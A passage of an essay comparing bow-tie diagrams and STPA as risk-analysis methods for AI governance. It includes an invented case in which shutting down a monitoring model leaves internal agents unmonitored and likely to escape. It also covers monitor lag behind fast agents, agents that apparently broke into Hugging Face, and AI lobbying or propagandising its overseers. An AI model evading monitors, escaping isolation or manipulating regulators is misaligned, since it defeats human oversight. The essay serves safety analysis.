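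Every safety device had worked as its designers intended. Scientists had once shown that the catalyst was safe with ethylbenzene, but the catalyst's composition had changed over the years and nobody had tested it again. A bow-tie team that shared the general belief that the two were safe together would have left this threat off the diagram. It might also have drawn the automatic system as a barrier, although that system helped cause the explosion.

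The Dutch inspectors mainly checked that the company had the right written procedures, with a few spot checks on whether staff used them. California's SB 53 could fail in a similar way, because a developer can publish and follow a safety framework based on an outdated belief about what its models can do.

Carlucci and colleagues describe similar problems inside an AI company. When an agent submits code with an explanation, even a careful reviewer may check whether the two match instead of judging the code independently. When the company upgrades the agent's model, the monitors watching it are still adjusted to the old one.

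*Engineering a Safer World*, an essay from the Future of Life Foundation named after a book by Leveson, adds an example from governance. If AI takes over research at a company, fewer people there could become whistleblowers. A law protecting whistleblowers would still work as written, but it would produce fewer warnings.

The objection is too broad in one respect, because a threat on a bow-tie doesn't have to be a failure. The delivery to Tank 912, for example, was normal but larger than the space left in the tank. A bow-tie can also expose a barrier whose parts all work but take too long. The main example Carlucci and colleagues give from their own analysis is a stop command that reaches an AI system too late. They mention a monitoring delay of 30 minutes. An agent that acted every 22 seconds, as those that broke into Hugging Face did, would take about 80 actions in that time. An analyst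 who timed the barrier would notice this. The method's real gap is the lack of any prompt to look for barriers that do harm *by working*.

### One order, two methods

Leveson's alternative is **system-theoretic process analysis (STPA)**, which treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, such as a regulator or a computer, gives orders to a process and learns from feedback what the process is doing. The controller acts on its own picture of the process, and accidents often happen when that picture is wrong. The analysis has four steps:

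1. List the losses to avoid and the hazardous states that could lead to them.
2. Draw who controls whom, with orders going down and feedback coming up.
3. Ask how each order could be unsafe.
4. Work out why a controller might give an unsafe order, or fail to give a necessary one.

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) uses this approach to examine a Dutch scandal in which officials wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud. An automated system had helped decide whom to suspect. Dobbe argues that the system took no account of what a false accusation did to a family. Many families went deep into debt and lost their homes or cars.

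An invented case shows how the two methods differ. Suppose a developer runs thousands of copies of an older model as software agents inside the company. A newer model, which the company also sells, reads the agents' records and halts any agent that misbehaves. A public authority discovers that criminals can use the newer model to attack hospitals, and orders the developer to switch it off within an hour. The developer obeys, and the agents keep running unmonitored.

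A bow-tie shows the authority's power and the company's monitoring as separate barriers. An analyst who checks what the monitoring depends on may find that it needs the newer model. But the diagram shows the authority's power only as protection, so the analyst has no particular reason to ask whether using that power could be dangerous.

STPA requires that question. Dobbe lists four ways in which control can go wrong, and the table applies them to the authority's order.

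| How the order could be unsafe | Example | Does a bow-tie prompt the question? |
|---|---|---|
| It is missing. | Tests expose the danger, but the director does nothing. | Yes, as a failed barrier |
| It does harm. | It switches off the model that watches the agents. | No |
| Its timing is wrong. | It arrives after criminals have copied the model. | Yes, if the analyst times the barrier |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long. | The authority lifts it before anyone has retested the model. | Only indirectly |

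The fourth step explains the harmful order. The authority sees the newer model as a product because the developer reports only on its customers. The missing feedback is a list of what each model does inside the company. With that list, the authority could tell the developer to pause the agents before switching off the model. This fix would take little effort, and another barrier against criminals would not have solved the problem.

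The bow-tie is better than STPA at showing what protection remains, and it can be used to estimate the added risk, which STPA doesn't do. Isolation is the only barrier left between the agents and outside systems, and its condition is "partly". If isolation and monitoring each fail one time in ten, independently, then the order to remove monitoring raised the chance of an escape from one in 100 to one in ten.

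In *A Comparison of the Bow-Tie and STAMP Approaches*, Chatzimichailidou, Ward and colleagues studied how to avoid leaving instruments inside patients after doctors insert a tube into a large vein. They analysed the problem with a bow-tie and, separately, with STAMP, the theory of accidents behind STPA. Both analyses were useful, and combining them helped. The bow-tie gave an overview of who was responsible for each control and what kept it working.

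Leveson's best evidence for STPA comes from a fertiliser plant, where it was compared with HAZOP, a study in which a team asks what would happen if flow, pressure or another condition departed from the design. The HAZOP team proposed 436 actions but missed a flaw in a gas valve's automatic controls that contributed to a hydrogen fire. A second team, less than half the size and with less than half the time, found the flaw using STPA without knowing about the fire. Leveson considers HAZOP broader than the bow-tie, so a bow-tie might well have missed the flaw too. However, this was only one plant, nobody there tried a bow-tie, and Leveson invented STPA.

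### What the bow-tie's defenders reply

In *Current State of Bow Tie Risk Assessment Method*, Krishna, McGrath and colleagues deny that the bow-tie needs a linear theory of accidents. They describe it as a summary of the controls an organisation relies on, whatever mechanism causes the harm. This is a fair defence of the diagram as a record, but the diagram is weaker as a way of discovering dangers, because a summary can contain only what somebody has already found.

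It therefore makes sense to use STPA first, at least for the most important barriers, and then put the results on a bow-tie. In the invented case, "an order removes the model that does the monitoring" becomes a degradation factor for the monitoring barrier, and "pause the agents first" becomes the degradation control for that factor. A minister can understand both entries without learning STPA.

One advantage of the bow-tie is that it is easy to read. Carlucci and colleagues' study of published safety frameworks produced about 50 separate points. They reasonably chose not to rank the hazards they found, because they lacked the necessary data from inside companies, but a minister who can afford two repairs needs to know which to choose. The bow-tie at least shows which lines have the fewest working barriers. The students' quick progress suggests that non-specialists can learn to draw one,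 though it is weaker evidence that they would interpret someone else's correctly.

STPA has its own limits with advanced AI. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) developed prompts to help analysts find ways people could lose control of AI. Their work so far covers a simple system in operation. They leave open whether the approach would work for superintelligence, and they don't fully address several interacting agents, self-improving AI, or situations without a single controller, all of which are among the cases that worry researchers most.

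STPA makes it easier to draw influence that runs backwards. *Engineering a Safer World* points out that a capable AI system could act on the people and institutions meant to control it, for example by lobbying regulators or spreading propaganda. A standard bow-tie has no arrow for this because its lines run from left to right. *Building Nonlinear, Systemic Bow Ties, Using Functional Barriers* (2024) proposes a nonlinear version. Extra arrows would make the diagram more accurate but harder to read, and readability is the main reason to draw one.

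### What the team doesn't know

A bow-tie mostly organises what the people drawing it already know. In the exam experiment, the experts concentrated on technical threats, while the students included more traditional ways to cheat, such as hidden notes. An AI company's engineers would probably draw a detailed left side but know little about how a hospital copes without computers. Adding a hospital manager to the team may improve the diagram more than better notation would.

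Analysts given the same task also draw different diagrams. The three experts' diagrams had only four threats in common. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that STPA has this problem too, because different analysts would draw different control structures.

Disagreement can be useful, because it gives a rough idea of what everyone has missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching and marking some, then seeing how many in a second catch carry a mark. If two teams independently list $n_1$ and $n_2$ threats, of which $m$ are on both lists, the total is roughly

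$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

The experts named 12 threats and the students 14, with 7 in common, which gives an estimated total of 24. Together they found 19, so about five were missing. The true total is probably higher, because both groups tend to notice the obvious threats. Krishna and colleagues also warn that a page full of barriers can give false comfort. Printing such an estimate beside the diagram would counter this.

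Developers may also change their behaviour once a barrier exists. Suppose they build ten dangerous models a year and their own checks stop half, so five reach the public. A new government test that stops 70 per cent of the dangerous models it receives should reduce this to 1.5. But if developers rely on the test and their own checks stop only 20 per cent, eight dangerous models reach the government and 2.4 get through. The test still helps, but less than the original diagram suggests. The authority can detect the change by planting a few dangerous models to measure how many its test misses, then using that rate to estimate how many dangerous models developers send it each year. If that number rises from five to eight and developers still build ten, their own checks have become weaker.
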